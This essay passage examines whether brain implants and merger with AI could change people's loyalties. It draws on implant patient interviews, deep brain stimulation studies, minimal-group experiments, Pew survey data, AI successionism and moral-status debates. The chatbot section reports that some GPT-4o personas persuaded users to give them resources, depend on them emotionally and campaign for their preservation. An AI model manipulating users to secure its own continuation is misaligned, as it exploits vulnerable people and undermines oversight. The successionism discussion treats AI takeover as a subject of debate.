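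Medical ethicists disagree about whether a brain-computer interface is a tool or part of the self. According to the review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, some compare the devices to sports equipment and artificial body parts, while Demetriades and colleagues fear that becoming more robotic makes a person less human. This question is separate from how users treat other people, and someone who becomes "less human" in this sense need not become less kind.

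Warwick also mentions a danger that doesn't depend on contempt. He thinks a soldier who fought from the safety of home, through a remote-controlled body on a distant battlefield, would feel much less responsible. This is plausible, but drone crews already fight from thousands of miles away without implants, and some are deeply distressed by what they have done. An implant that let a soldier feel through the machine might make the battlefield seem closer.

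### Six people with a seizure-warning implant

The best-known evidence about how patients relate to a device that reads their brain comes from a trial in Australia. NeuroVista, a Seattle company, had developed an implant to predict epileptic seizures, and from 2010 doctors tested it in fifteen people whose epilepsy did not respond well to drugs. Each patient had sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain, wired to a unit implanted in the chest that sent the recordings to a handheld device. Software learned the patterns that came before each patient's seizures, and when it detected them, the device warned the patient with a red light and a beep.

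The system gave the patient advice but did not stimulate her brain, and she decided whether to take medicine, lie down or carry on. It had one feature of the merger that Musk and others imagine, though it was nothing like strong AI. It learned from her brain and gave her information about herself that she did not have.

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. They asked open-ended questions because they thought standard questionnaires would miss what was particular to each person, and then sorted the answers into themes: life with epilepsy, the sense of control and the sense of self.

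Four of the six patients said the device gave them more confidence or control. One of them felt able to do activities such as playing cricket, and said the device had not changed him as a person. Another said the device "became me" and that with it she had found herself. Of the other two patients, one ignored the warnings and carried on as before, and the other felt she had lost control of her life and became severely depressed.

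The journalist Christine Kenneally met two people from the trial for her New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). One was Rita Leggett, who had the operation at 49. She had been bullied at school because of her epilepsy, and had once broken her jaw in a fall during a seizure. The device worked very well for her, as it did for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial. It warned her early enough for her medicine to take effect, and she stopped having seizures. "We were calibrated together," she told Kenneally. "We became one."

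Hannah Galvin hated her implant almost from the start. She had wanted to be a dancer, and coped with her epilepsy by thinking about it as little as possible. The device detected as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about, so its warning light flashed constantly. She said it felt as if there was someone in her head who wasn't her. She became depressed, and was enormously relieved when surgeons took the device out.

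The two women had the same hardware, so the hardware alone can't explain why one felt she had merged with it and the other felt invaded. The information they received from it seems to have mattered more. Leggett received occasional warnings that she could act on, which let her leave home without fear, while Galvin received constant proof of an illness she had tried to ignore. On Clark's thesis, the device might have been part of Leggett's mind, because it was always with her and she trusted it, but not part of the mind of the patient who ignored the warnings.

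Gilbert believes that Leggett and her device together formed a new person. Judy Illes, a co-author of the interview study, disagrees about implants in general. The Day quotes her as saying that they do not change who a person fundamentally perceives herself to be. The same article suggests that Leggett's new ability to manage her illness, rather than the chip, may have changed her life. That fits what Leggett told Gilbert about being able to bake and take a bath safely. A drug that stopped her seizures might have changed her almost as much, though she probably wouldn't have said that she had become one with the drug.

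The interviews are good evidence that people can react to the same implant in very different ways, but they can't show how common each reaction is. Gilbert and colleagues say that the results do not generalise to a larger population. The patients were also speaking from memory. Gilbert first contacted Leggett two years after she lost the device, and grief may have made her remember it more fondly.

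### Losing the device

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. Nobody could help if a battery failed or a wire broke, so Leggett's implant had to come out, although her doctors let her keep it as long as they could. She felt she had left part of herself at the hospital. She began to cry and said "I miss my device" when Kenneally asked about it more than six years later.

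Her grief had nothing to do with contempt for people without implants, but it shows how much power a manufacturer could have over someone who depends on its product, whatever her legal rights. A person who would do almost anything to keep her implant has a strong reason to vote for subsidies to the company, or to forgive it for misusing her data. She could care about other people as much as before and still side with the company against them. This resembles Priya's conflict of interest over electricity more than Ana's change of values.

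A trusted device is also well placed to steer its user. Leggett rightly took her medicine when the light came on, and she could roughly check the advice by whether she had seizures. She would have no such check on a device's advice about whom to trust or how to vote. If she had learned to rely on the device for her health, she might also rely on it for these decisions, where she had much less reason to trust it.

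Greater confidence may itself be a risk. The woman who felt the implant had become her told Gilbert that she could do anything and that nothing could stop her. His team describe this as a distorted view of her capacities, but also treat it as part of her recovery. Some exaggeration is understandable after decades of fear. But if an implant did make someone much more powerful, the same feeling could lead them to ignore people who tried to restrain them.

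### Changes after deep brain stimulation

Leggett's implant could affect her only through the information it gave her. Deep brain stimulation, which doctors have long used for Parkinson's disease, sends electrical pulses into regions deep in the brain, so it might change moods or motives directly. Well over 100,000 people have had the operation.

In *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, Gilbert describes a case that doctors published in 1999. When pulses were delivered to the wrong place in her brain, the patient stayed alert but leaned to one side, began to cry and said she was disgusted with life and no longer wished to live. It is reasonable to worry that other pulses might dull pity or guilt, though despair is a cruder effect than a lasting change in whom someone cares about.

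Less dramatic changes may matter more because they last. Kenneally describes a 2006 French study of patients whose operations had otherwise succeeded. Two years after surgery, 65 percent had seen their marriage or relationship break down, and 64 percent wanted to leave their careers. Their intellect and levels of depression had not changed, and some were less anxious. One patient felt like an electronic doll, and another like a remote-controlled RoboCop.

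Other explanations for these figures are at least as good as the change of loyalty that the risk argument predicts. Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness, and that the relationship broke down when the symptoms went away. A man who no longer needs his wife to dress him may become a different sort of husband without caring less about her. Doctors also usually reduce patients' Parkinson's drugs after the operation, and those drugs affect motivation and mood. To find out how much the stimulation contributed, researchers would need to know how many similar patients without implants left their partners or wanted to change jobs over the same two years.

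Individual accounts vary. One woman felt fifteen years younger and injured her back trying to lift a pool table. A man noticed that his new confidence was making life hard for his wife, which suggests that he still cared how she felt. Another woman became so impulsive that her family told her they grieved for the person she used to be.

Researchers also disagree about how often these effects occur. Kenneally writes that the great majority of patients benefit, though some occasionally report problems such as abnormally high spirits or excessive sexual desire. In *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018), Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that philosophers increasingly wrote about changes of personality and identity, although very few original studies had demonstrated them. Gilbert had spent years collecting accounts of such changes,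 which makes his criticism of the evidence somewhat more credible.

Striking stories may get too much attention, but published reports may also understate how common the changes are. Gilbert told Kenneally that companies don't have to publish failed trials, and that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did badly, so some of the worst outcomes may go unpublished.

A patient's condition before surgery also seems to matter. In a study of 17 people with deep brain stimulators, summarised by Gilbert and colleagues, those who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards. This makes it harder to attribute the estrangement to the device alone. It also means results from people who have been ill for years may not apply to healthy people who want an implant to enhance themselves.

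Gilbert and colleagues also warn that people can become estranged from themselves without noticing. Relatives may see a change that the patient misses or regards as an improvement. Their testimony would be especially useful for studying loyalty, because someone like Ana, who had come to despise dementia patients, would not report her contempt as a side effect.

### Life with a movement implant

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. The surgery put more than a thousand electrodes into his motor cortex, and the device turns the signals they pick up into cursor movements and clicks (Kantrowitz, 2024). Arbaugh has compared moving the cursor to using the Force in *Star Wars*. He has spent long nights playing computer games and says he depends less on other people for everyday tasks.

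A few weeks after the operation, most of the implant's threads slipped out of place and he lost much of his control over the cursor. He has said he cried when he thought he might lose the ability for good. Neuralink's engineers changed the software, and he regained control. Like Leggett, he had quickly come to value something the device let him do.

Arbaugh's independence could be relevant to loyalty. Bernal thought scientists' need for other people's work helped keep the species together, and an implant that made its user need nobody might weaken that tie. Arbaugh's implant is very far from doing that. It lets him send a message or start a game without calling for help, as most people already can, and that may make it easier for him to be a friend rather than a patient.

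In The Economist's *What does a brain-computer interface feel like?*, another user, O'Keefe, called the direct link between brain and computer a further step in human evolution. But when the interviewer asked whether he felt enhanced, he said no. He said he was proud and grateful but did not see himself as "some super being", just "a bloke who got involved in a process".

The cases of Arbaugh and O'Keefe are evidence against the claim that controlling a computer by thought automatically makes people feel superior. They are weaker evidence about implants that would make people superior in some respect, because both men gained abilities that most people already have and had good reason to be grateful to the doctors and engineers who helped them. A healthy investor who bought an implant to outwit her rivals would start with different motives and might gain a real advantage.

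### Measuring concern for other people

None of these interviews measured how much people cared about others before and after receiving an implant. Gilbert and colleagues asked about control and the self, and patients mentioned family or friends only to explain how they felt. We can learn little from the published quotations about whether Leggett became more or less generous.

Péron, Le Jeune and colleagues tested people with Parkinson's disease before and after they received deep brain stimulators (*Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation Affects Theory of Mind Network*, 2010). Afterwards the patients were worse at judging what people were feeling from photographs of their eyes. This is more worrying than anything Leggett or Arbaugh said, because someone who misses signs of distress may do harm without meaning to. But recognising a feeling is different from caring about it, and even a devoted friend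 may read faces badly.

Researchers could run a direct test by giving each patient $100, before surgery and again a year later, to split between himself and a charity for strangers. Patients still waiting for the operation would make the same choices for comparison.

Finding enough people is difficult. Suppose that individual changes in giving have a standard deviation of $20, so that about two thirds of them are within $20 of the average change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $5 fall caused by the implant, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 250 people in each group. With 15 in each group, the size of the whole NeuroVista trial, the smallest fall they could reliably detect would be about $20.

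Trials of brain–computer interfaces are far too small to detect a modest change in generosity. Enough patients receive deep brain stimulation to detect one, and hospitals could begin such a study now. It would show whether electrical stimulation of particular brain regions affects generosity, but not how a connection to strong AI would affect it.

A person can also be generous without being loyal to unaugmented people. Tomasz, the councillor who favoured the people he was linked to, might give away as much money as ever, but give it to them. Researchers could test for this by asking patients to divide the $100 between two strangers, one with the same implant and one without. Both strangers would need to have the same illness, because many people feel close to fellow patients regardless of implants.

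## How people without implants regard AI and enhanced people

Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, began asking schoolboys to divide money between anonymous members of different groups. He wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group, and he found that a meaningless label is enough. This is the main experimental reason to expect people with implants to favour each other, and it is also a reason to expect people without implants to do the same.

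### Favouring a meaningless group

Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes the first study, in which 64 boys aged 14 and 15 came in groups of eight and guessed how many dots they had seen. The researchers privately told each boy that he was an overestimator or an underestimator, but had assigned the labels at random. The boys knew each other from school but didn't know who had which label. Each boy then divided rewards between pairs of other boys, identified only by code number and group, and could not give himself anything.

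In the second study described in Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, 48 boys in three sets of 16 looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and the researchers pretended to group them by the artist they preferred. Each boy then chose how to reward a member of his own group and a member of the other group from tables of paired points. In a typical table, he could give 7 points to his own group's member and 1 to the other, 13 to each, or 19 to his own and 25 to the other. Choosing 7 and 1 gave his own group 12 fewer points than choosing 19 and 25, but put it 6 points ahead instead of 6 behind.

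*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports that the boys favoured their own group in both studies. In the second, the size of their group's lead over the other influenced them most clearly, even when a bigger lead left their own group with less.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the favouritism. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries tested, though its strength varied. The paper also summarises a 2017 review of four decades of research, which found that people discriminated more when they believed they had chosen their group, when its members shared a common fate, and when researchers had encouraged them to think about loyalty or competition. Reminders of equality reduced the bias.

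People who buy an implant would have chosen their group, and if they all depended on one company's updates, they would also share a fate. On this evidence, they should favour each other more than the boys in Tajfel's experiments did.

However, the groups themselves may matter less than Tajfel thought. In *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, Deschrijver and Ramsey challenge the usual explanation that people discriminate because they identify with a group. According to Open Forum's *Heads or tails we hate you*, participants who had not been divided into groups still discriminated over differences between individuals, even one as trivial as the result of a coin toss.

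If that is right, an augmented person might give less to someone without an implant merely because that person is different, without thinking of other augmented people as "we". The test in which patients divide $100 between a stranger with the same implant and one without would therefore also need pairs of strangers who differ in something trivial, such as their favourite painter. Otherwise, researchers might mistake a dislike of any difference for loyalty to people with implants.

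### From favouritism to domination

Points in the second study were worth a tenth of a penny each, according to Age of the Sage's *social identity theory, henri tajfel, john turner*. The 12 points a boy sacrificed therefore came to little more than a penny, which wasn't his own money. He could not take away anyone's vote, and he had no reason to think that the boy who received less would suffer. Most people favour their own children far more than this without trying to dominate other families.

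Bias towards an invented group does not necessarily predict bias towards a real one. In *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race* (Straka, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), children showed the usual favouritism towards an invented group, but its strength was unrelated to their preferences between racial groups. The effect was clearer among White children than among Black children. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* sets out a larger test in many societies, comparing bias towards an invented group with bias towards a cousin or a fellow citizen.

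Mild favouritism may not even preserve an existing inequality. Suppose that augmented and unaugmented people are equally numerous, and that the augmented start with 90 percent of the money. Each year everybody gives away all their money, 60 percent of it to their own group. After one year the augmented hold 58 percent of the total, 54 from each other and 4 from the unaugmented. After two years they hold about 52 percent. To stay at 90 percent, they would have to give the unaugmented less than 5 percent of their money.

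Real people keep most of their wealth and may use it to earn more, so ownership and earning power preserve the inequality, and favouritism adds only a little. The psychology of favouritism is more relevant to whether powerful people would tolerate harm to outsiders. The 2017 review found more discrimination when people saw the other group as immoral, so a belief that unaugmented people were dangerous or backward might do more damage than merely labelling them as a separate group.

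### Successionists without implants

Ideas can also lead people to side with machines. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity.
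2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on from human-level intelligence to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is true at present, but governments that disagree about most things have still restricted some weapons. The fourth fits the history of humans and other animals better than it fits human society, where the most intelligent people rarely rule. Succession might also be terrible even if it is inevitable.

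Sutton therefore gave separate reasons to welcome it. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a triumph for a very old human project, and he sees AI as the latest great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He argued that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He thinks it is "our choice" whether to see them as offspring to be proud of or strangers to fear. In an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he had said more bluntly that biological extinction was "not the point" because human understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans".

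Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that Sutton and people like him were "playing dice with humanity's future". Patel objected that kinship guarantees very little. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would be happy to hand power to a future generation of them. He wanted AI to have good values for the same reason parents try to teach their children honesty, even though they cannot plan their children's lives.

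Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he is open to change because he thinks the state of the world is pretty bad. He agreed that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with calling succession inevitable. Succession may not happen if people can refuse it, and it isn't voluntary for those who refuse if it happens anyway.

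Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the other well-known example, but his views come mostly from other people's accounts of a quarrel with Elon Musk. According to Business Insider's summary of a New York Times report, Page predicted at a party in 2015 that humans would merge with intelligent machines and that various forms of intelligence would then compete. Musk objected that machines would wipe out humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a similar quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). Musk repeated the "specieist" story under oath in April 2026, while suing OpenAI. In the same testimony, Musk described Neuralink's goal as AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

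If these accounts are accurate, Page and Musk both expected or wanted people to merge with machines, but they disagreed about whose side to take. Someone can favour merger because he wants digital minds to flourish or because he fears them.

The economist Robin Hanson gives successionists an evolutionary argument in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals, however similar, but indulge descendants who differ from them. Hanson says AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit our culture, and DNA is only one way of passing things on. But his definition is so broad that a pebble set rolling by another pebble counts as its descendant, as he admits, though he thinks such descendants have little value. A fraudster who learned the trade from a victim would also count as the victim's descendant. Parents love their children for reasons well beyond inheritance,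 and a commenter on Hanson's post similarly argues that people are attached to particular human beings and to humanity, not to descendants as such.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander is willing to consider AI successors only if they have certain qualities that make human life valuable, such as consciousness. Many successionists could accept this in principle, but they would still need a way to tell whether an AI had those qualities before handing anything over, since a mistake might be irreversible.

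### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who build AI while knowing its risks feel a painful conflict, and that successionism, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir, removes the pain by letting them see themselves as heroes instead of villains. Commenters replied that this kind of explanation could discredit almost any belief, including the belief that AI is dangerous, which might appeal to people who like to feel they know an important secret. Kulveit also gives separate arguments that successionism is false, including that most people want their children to inherit the future.

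Open successionists seem to be rare. A Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* describes their position as niche but held by some influential people. A larger number may expect AI to take over without wanting it to. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man who builds AI at a major laboratory as saying that rule by a benevolent AI is "not my preferred outcome" but better than everyone dying. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an Axios report that many people at Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. It also quotes a denial by Jan Leike, who works on alignment there, that he supports doing so. The man Teslo met does not identify with machines as Sutton does, but his resignation could have much the same effect as Sutton's enthusiasm if it kept people from resisting.

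The word "successionist" may also obscure a view that is more relevant to merger. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still want "posthumans" to replace our species, as long as they become those posthumans themselves. Torres is a fierce critic of these people, and some of them would deny wanting anyone replaced. Still, someone with this view could sincerely claim to be on humanity's side, because she would count her future self as part of humanity, even though she expected people who were not transformed to disappear.

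### Attachment to chatbots

AI can also win people over by keeping them company. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown fond of it protested so strongly that OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. Kulveit writes that some GPT-4o personas, the characters the model adopts in long conversations, have persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He thinks a kind of natural selection favours personas that claim to be conscious or in need of protection, because users keep them going and spread them, while companies train their assistants to seem harmless and content.

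These users show that a person can become loyal to a machine through an ordinary screen, but their cases don't establish how common this is. Campaigning for a chatbot is also not evidence that someone has turned against people. Someone who wants a favourite model preserved may be as kind to their neighbours as before, and some campaigners may be right that AI deserves moral consideration.

Closeness to humanlike machines could change how people see each other. *AI induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five studies, two using AI with a physical form, such as robots, and three using AI without one. Participants who saw emotional and social abilities in AI tended to see people as less human. Kim and McGill propose that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see humans and machines as more alike, and so come to see other people as a little more like machines. The choices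 in these studies concerned products and companies, so they provide little evidence about loyalty in politics or war. But the result suggests that people could lose some of their regard for others without feeling any hostility towards them.

### What merger would add

Sutton, Page and the chatbot campaigners sided with machines without having implants, so merger isn't necessary for that. It is harder to tell whether merger would be enough to make someone side with machines. Noland Arbaugh, who has a Neuralink implant, shows no sign of doing so, but his implant doesn't connect him to a strong AI that talks to him all day.

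Comparing merged people with people who use the same AI without an implant would help show how much merger itself changes loyalty. If 3 percent of users without implants and 4 percent of merged people came to put machines first, merger would add only one percentage point. It might add much more by making the AI constantly present and painful to leave. A chatbot user can stop using it and may find that her affection fades after a few weeks, but someone who lost part of her memory whenever she disconnected would rarely stay disconnected long enough for that to happen.

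The power of people who side with AI matters at least as much as their number. The co-founder of a giant technology company can do a great deal to displace humanity, with or without an implant, while a lonely user who loves a chatbot can do little. Merger would be most dangerous if it gave great power to people who already held successionist ideas, or attracted unusually many of them.

### Public opinion on brain chips

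Most Americans do not want a brain chip to improve their thinking. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 US adults in November 2021 and published the results in March 2022, according to *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology* in Becker's Hospital Review. Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 78 percent would not want a chip to process information faster and more accurately, while 20 percent would. It also reports that 56 percent thought widespread use of such chips would be bad for society, 13 percent thought it would be good, and the rest were unsure.

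The purpose of the chip made a large difference:

| Use of the implant | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring movement to paralysed people | 77% | 8% |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% |

Twenty percent of American adults, or about 50 million people, wanted a chip, far more than the small elite that Vinge worried about. More people wanted a chip than thought chips would be good for society, so at least 7 percent of adults wanted one for themselves without expecting society to benefit. Some may have been unsure about the effect on society, but others may have wanted to keep up, since 60 percent of all respondents expected most people to feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common.

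Respondents shared several of the worries in the risk argument. Fifty-seven percent expected chips to widen the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans, and 10 percent expected them to narrow it. About half thought hacking and unwanted changes to the brain would happen a lot. Twenty-four percent thought people with chips would make better decisions, while 31 percent expected worse ones. Highly religious people were especially opposed, with 68 percent calling the idea bad and 7 percent calling it good, but even the least religious were more likely to call it bad than good.

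These answers are now five years old, from a year before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before Arbaugh's operation. Only 5 percent of respondents had heard a lot about the idea. Opinions had changed little since 2016, when Pew asked a similar question and two thirds did not want a chip, but strong AI might give people new reasons for or against one. Respondents were also judging a technology, and people can disapprove of a technology without disliking those who use it, just as many people disapprove of cosmetic surgery but are fond of a friend who has had it.

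### Seeing enhanced people as less human

In experiments reported in *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) tested how people judge someone who uses a product to improve their mental abilities. Participants saw users who went beyond normal levels as less capable of emotion and more like robots, but did not dehumanise people who used the same products to recover lost abilities. The researchers also found that dehumanisation played a key part in people's reluctance to use such products themselves.

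The products were the same in both cases, so the technology alone can't have put participants off. They may have seen restoration as a return to being fully human and enhancement as a departure from it, or taken the wish for extra ability as a sign of coldness and ambition. Pew's respondents made a similar distinction when they favoured implants for paralysis. If a software update turned a patient's restorative implant into an enhancement, neighbours who had sympathised with her might start to find her robotic, even though the device was the same.

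The participants judged people described to them in an experiment, and might judge colleagues or relatives less harshly. People can also admire those they dehumanise. A customer might admire an enhanced worker's competence, for example, but prefer to hear bad news from someone else. In *Served by a cyborg*, Hess, Mende and colleagues studied customers' reactions to "frontline cyborgs", service staff with technology that takes their abilities beyond natural limits. They measured whether customers saw these workers as superhuman, less human, warm or competent, and how each judgement affected satisfaction and loyalty to the business.

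In *Robot Or Human?*, Bernd Schmitt, who worked on the 2019 experiments, uses the term "anti-robot speciesism" for treating robots as fundamentally different from people even when nobody can tell them apart. If people felt the same way about implants, augmented people could not win acceptance by behaving normally. De Garis's Terrans take this attitude to Cyborgs.

### How rejection could bring augmented people together

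Suppose a lawyer gets an implant that improves her memory, and her colleagues begin to find her cold. They stop inviting her to lunch, and a client asks for a lawyer who is "still human". She starts spending her evenings with other people who have implants, partly because they don't stare, and hears that some of them have been treated worse than she has. The implant has made her part of a group with a grievance. When a friend from the group applies for a job at her firm, she pushes for him over a better candidate, and her colleagues conclude that they were right about her.

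Social psychologists call part of this process rejection–identification. People who expect prejudice against their group often identify with it more strongly, which seems to protect their self-respect. This research mostly concerns ethnic minorities and other groups with less power than the majority, whereas the lawyer may be richer and more capable than the people who avoid her. The snub might not bother her, or she might resent it more because she thinks she deserves respect. Studies of invented groups do not settle this, since high-status groups discriminated more in some and less in others.

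An augmented person who feels that she shares a fate with other augmented people may start to favour them. This part of the argument is better supported, because a sense of common fate increased favouritism in experiments. De Garis predicted a similar feedback loop for Cyborgs, and it could work even if the implant did not change her values.

She might also respond by hiding the implant, switching it off or having it removed. Pew found that 59 percent of Americans would find brain chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. A switch would also make it easier for her to leave the group, unless her job depended on keeping the implant on.

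Fear of rejection may also affect who gets an implant. If many people refuse because they don't want others to see them as robots, a larger share of those who go ahead will be people who care little what others think. Some will be patients with pressing needs or independent-minded enthusiasts, but others may already have weak ties to the people around them. Researchers who compared augmented people with everyone else might then blame the implant for a difference that existed before the operation.

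Laws against discrimination could protect the lawyer at work and give her less reason to retreat into a group of other augmented people. Such laws make sense while augmented people are few and vulnerable. If augmented people became much more powerful than everyone else, her unaugmented colleagues would need protection most.

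## Whether enhanced people could claim a higher moral status

In 2002 three specialists in health law proposed a treaty against creating a new kind of human being. They feared that the new people would see everyone else as inferior and enslave or kill them, or that everyone else would attack first. Philosophers have since asked whether people with greatly enhanced minds might actually have a higher moral status than the rest of humanity. If they did, other people's interests would count for less than theirs, and treating other people in some ways that now look monstrous might be permissible.

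Proving that a higher moral status is possible, or impossible, would do little to help predict how safe unaugmented people would be. Augmented people might sincerely believe they have a higher status when they don't, or they might have one, know it, and never take advantage of it.

### A treaty to protect the species

*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) sets out the text of a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Member countries would have to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos, eggs or sperm deliberately given an inheritable genetic change. They would also have to regulate fertility clinics and could not opt out of any article. The treaty would not restrict brain implants or AI.

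Part of the case for the treaty is the danger to the children and their mothers. Annas and colleagues also expect that people who can clone a child will try to make a better one. Success, they argue, would create a new species or subspecies, whose members would probably see ordinary humans as savages fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans, seeing the threat, might kill them first. Annas and colleagues therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They want a ban so that anyone who favours the technology has to argue for changing the law.

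The draft treaty bases human rights on common humanity. A being outside the species would have an uncertain claim to those rights and perhaps less reason to respect them, which helps explain the alarm. IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, an essay from a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, instead bases rights on being a person, whether "ape, human, posthuman, or machine". On that view, a new species would not in principle threaten anyone's rights, though its members might still ignore them.

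Implants are less likely than genetic changes to split humanity into two species. Augmented people could have children with anyone, and those children would be born unaugmented. But implants could open a gap in ability much faster, since a company can update all its implants overnight.

Governments could not agree even on a narrower treaty to ban human cloning. France and Germany had asked the United Nations to negotiate one, but in November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003).

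### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, answers that any society contains groups that might decide to enslave or kill others, and that the laws and institutions that exist to stop them already protect people of very unequal abilities. He also expects a continuum of differently modified people that overlaps with the unmodified, which would leave no clear line between opposing sides. He notes that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already band together to kill the shortest tenth, but doesn't.

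The example shows that a group that could win a war won't necessarily start one. But some features of height make this particular war pointless. Tall people have short children and friends, and they would gain very little. They would also have to worry about the precedent. If the tallest 90 percent got rid of the shortest tenth seven times in a row, fewer than half of the original population would remain. People of middling ability would have the same reason to protect the least able if ability formed a continuum. If a wide gap separated the augmented from everyone else, those above it would have much less to fear from the precedent, unless they expected the next upgrade to leave them behind too.

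Institutions also depend on the people who run them. Police and courts can usually catch a brilliant fraudster because the state has plenty of clever people. If augmented people were far cleverer than anyone else, the state could restrain them only with the help of other augmented people, so unaugmented people would be relying on the augmented to disagree among themselves. Institutions can also do the harm themselves. Slavery was legal in many countries for centuries, and Bostrom himself mentions the coercive eugenics programmes that governments ran in the twentieth century.

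Bostrom gives a different answer for the most extreme case, a being that could take over the planet alone or in a small group. He thinks anyone planning to create or become such a being would have a duty to make sure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. Once the difference in ability is large enough, safety depends on character, and Vinge's doubts about amplified humans apply again. In 2005, Bostrom thought superintelligent machines might raise this concern in a few decades.

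So the reply works well for moderate differences and poorly for enormous ones. The largest difference people have experienced is the one between themselves and other animals. Human institutions protect animals from some kinds of cruelty but also organise their slaughter, and most people accept this because they think animals have lower moral status.

### Whether anyone could rank above a person

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose article *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) started the present dispute, doubts that any enhancement could give people a higher moral status. On the account he favours, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, answer to others for it and hold them to account. Personhood is a threshold, so once someone has these abilities, having more of them makes no difference to their status. In the same way, a 60-year-old constitutional lawyer gets no more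 votes than an 18-year-old. Someone enhanced to reason vastly better than anyone alive would still be a person, with the same moral status as any other.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, disagrees. He first distinguishes two meanings of "moral enhancement". Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have proposed boosting people's empathy and cooperativeness, which would improve how they behave. Raising people's moral status would instead mean that others ought to treat them better. Either kind of enhancement might occur without the other.

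Agar considers enhancement by "cybernetic means" as well as by genes or drugs. He gives the example of a sheep with machine parts that give it a human being's mental powers. Such a sheep would be a person, and Buchanan would agree, but they disagree about whether a person could rise to a higher moral status.

Agar answers the threshold argument with the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement beyond a strong threshold affects status, whereas very large improvements beyond a weak one might, though moderate ones don't. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but someone who improves enough will move up. Similarly, everyone alive today might have the same moral status because the differences between them are moderate.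 Human equality is therefore compatible with a higher status, but the distinction is not evidence that one exists.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explains what a higher status might consist of. He argues that few people believe anyone is absolutely inviolable. Most accept that it could be right to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to stop the killing of enough others, a number he sets at about 1,000 for the sake of argument. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose genetically enhanced minds are further above ours than ours are above those of the cleverest animals. It might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 900 or 950 supra-persons. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

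These figures are invented, but they make the idea concrete. Buchanan still wanted to know what could give someone the higher status, and McMahan suspects he is right that more of the same abilities would not be enough. But entirely new abilities might emerge, as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from simpler abilities in our animal ancestors. One he suggests is a strong form of free will, which people have often believed they have but may not. Another is the ability to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. He admits that these speculations prove nothing.

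McMahan writes only about genetic enhancement, but a link between brains seems a more obvious way to share mental states. Warwick's link to his wife conveyed none of her pain. Someone whose link let her feel other people's pain as they felt it would have a better claim to higher status than someone who could only calculate faster. She would also be less likely to abuse that status, although she might feel only the pain of people who also had implants.

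Agar thinks people should not expect to be able to describe the higher status in advance, because if it depends on a mental ability, those who lack that ability cannot properly understand it. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which a person really understands only if she can work through the key steps of the proof. Similarly, anyone who really understood how "post-persons" reason could reason that way herself, and so would already be a post-person.

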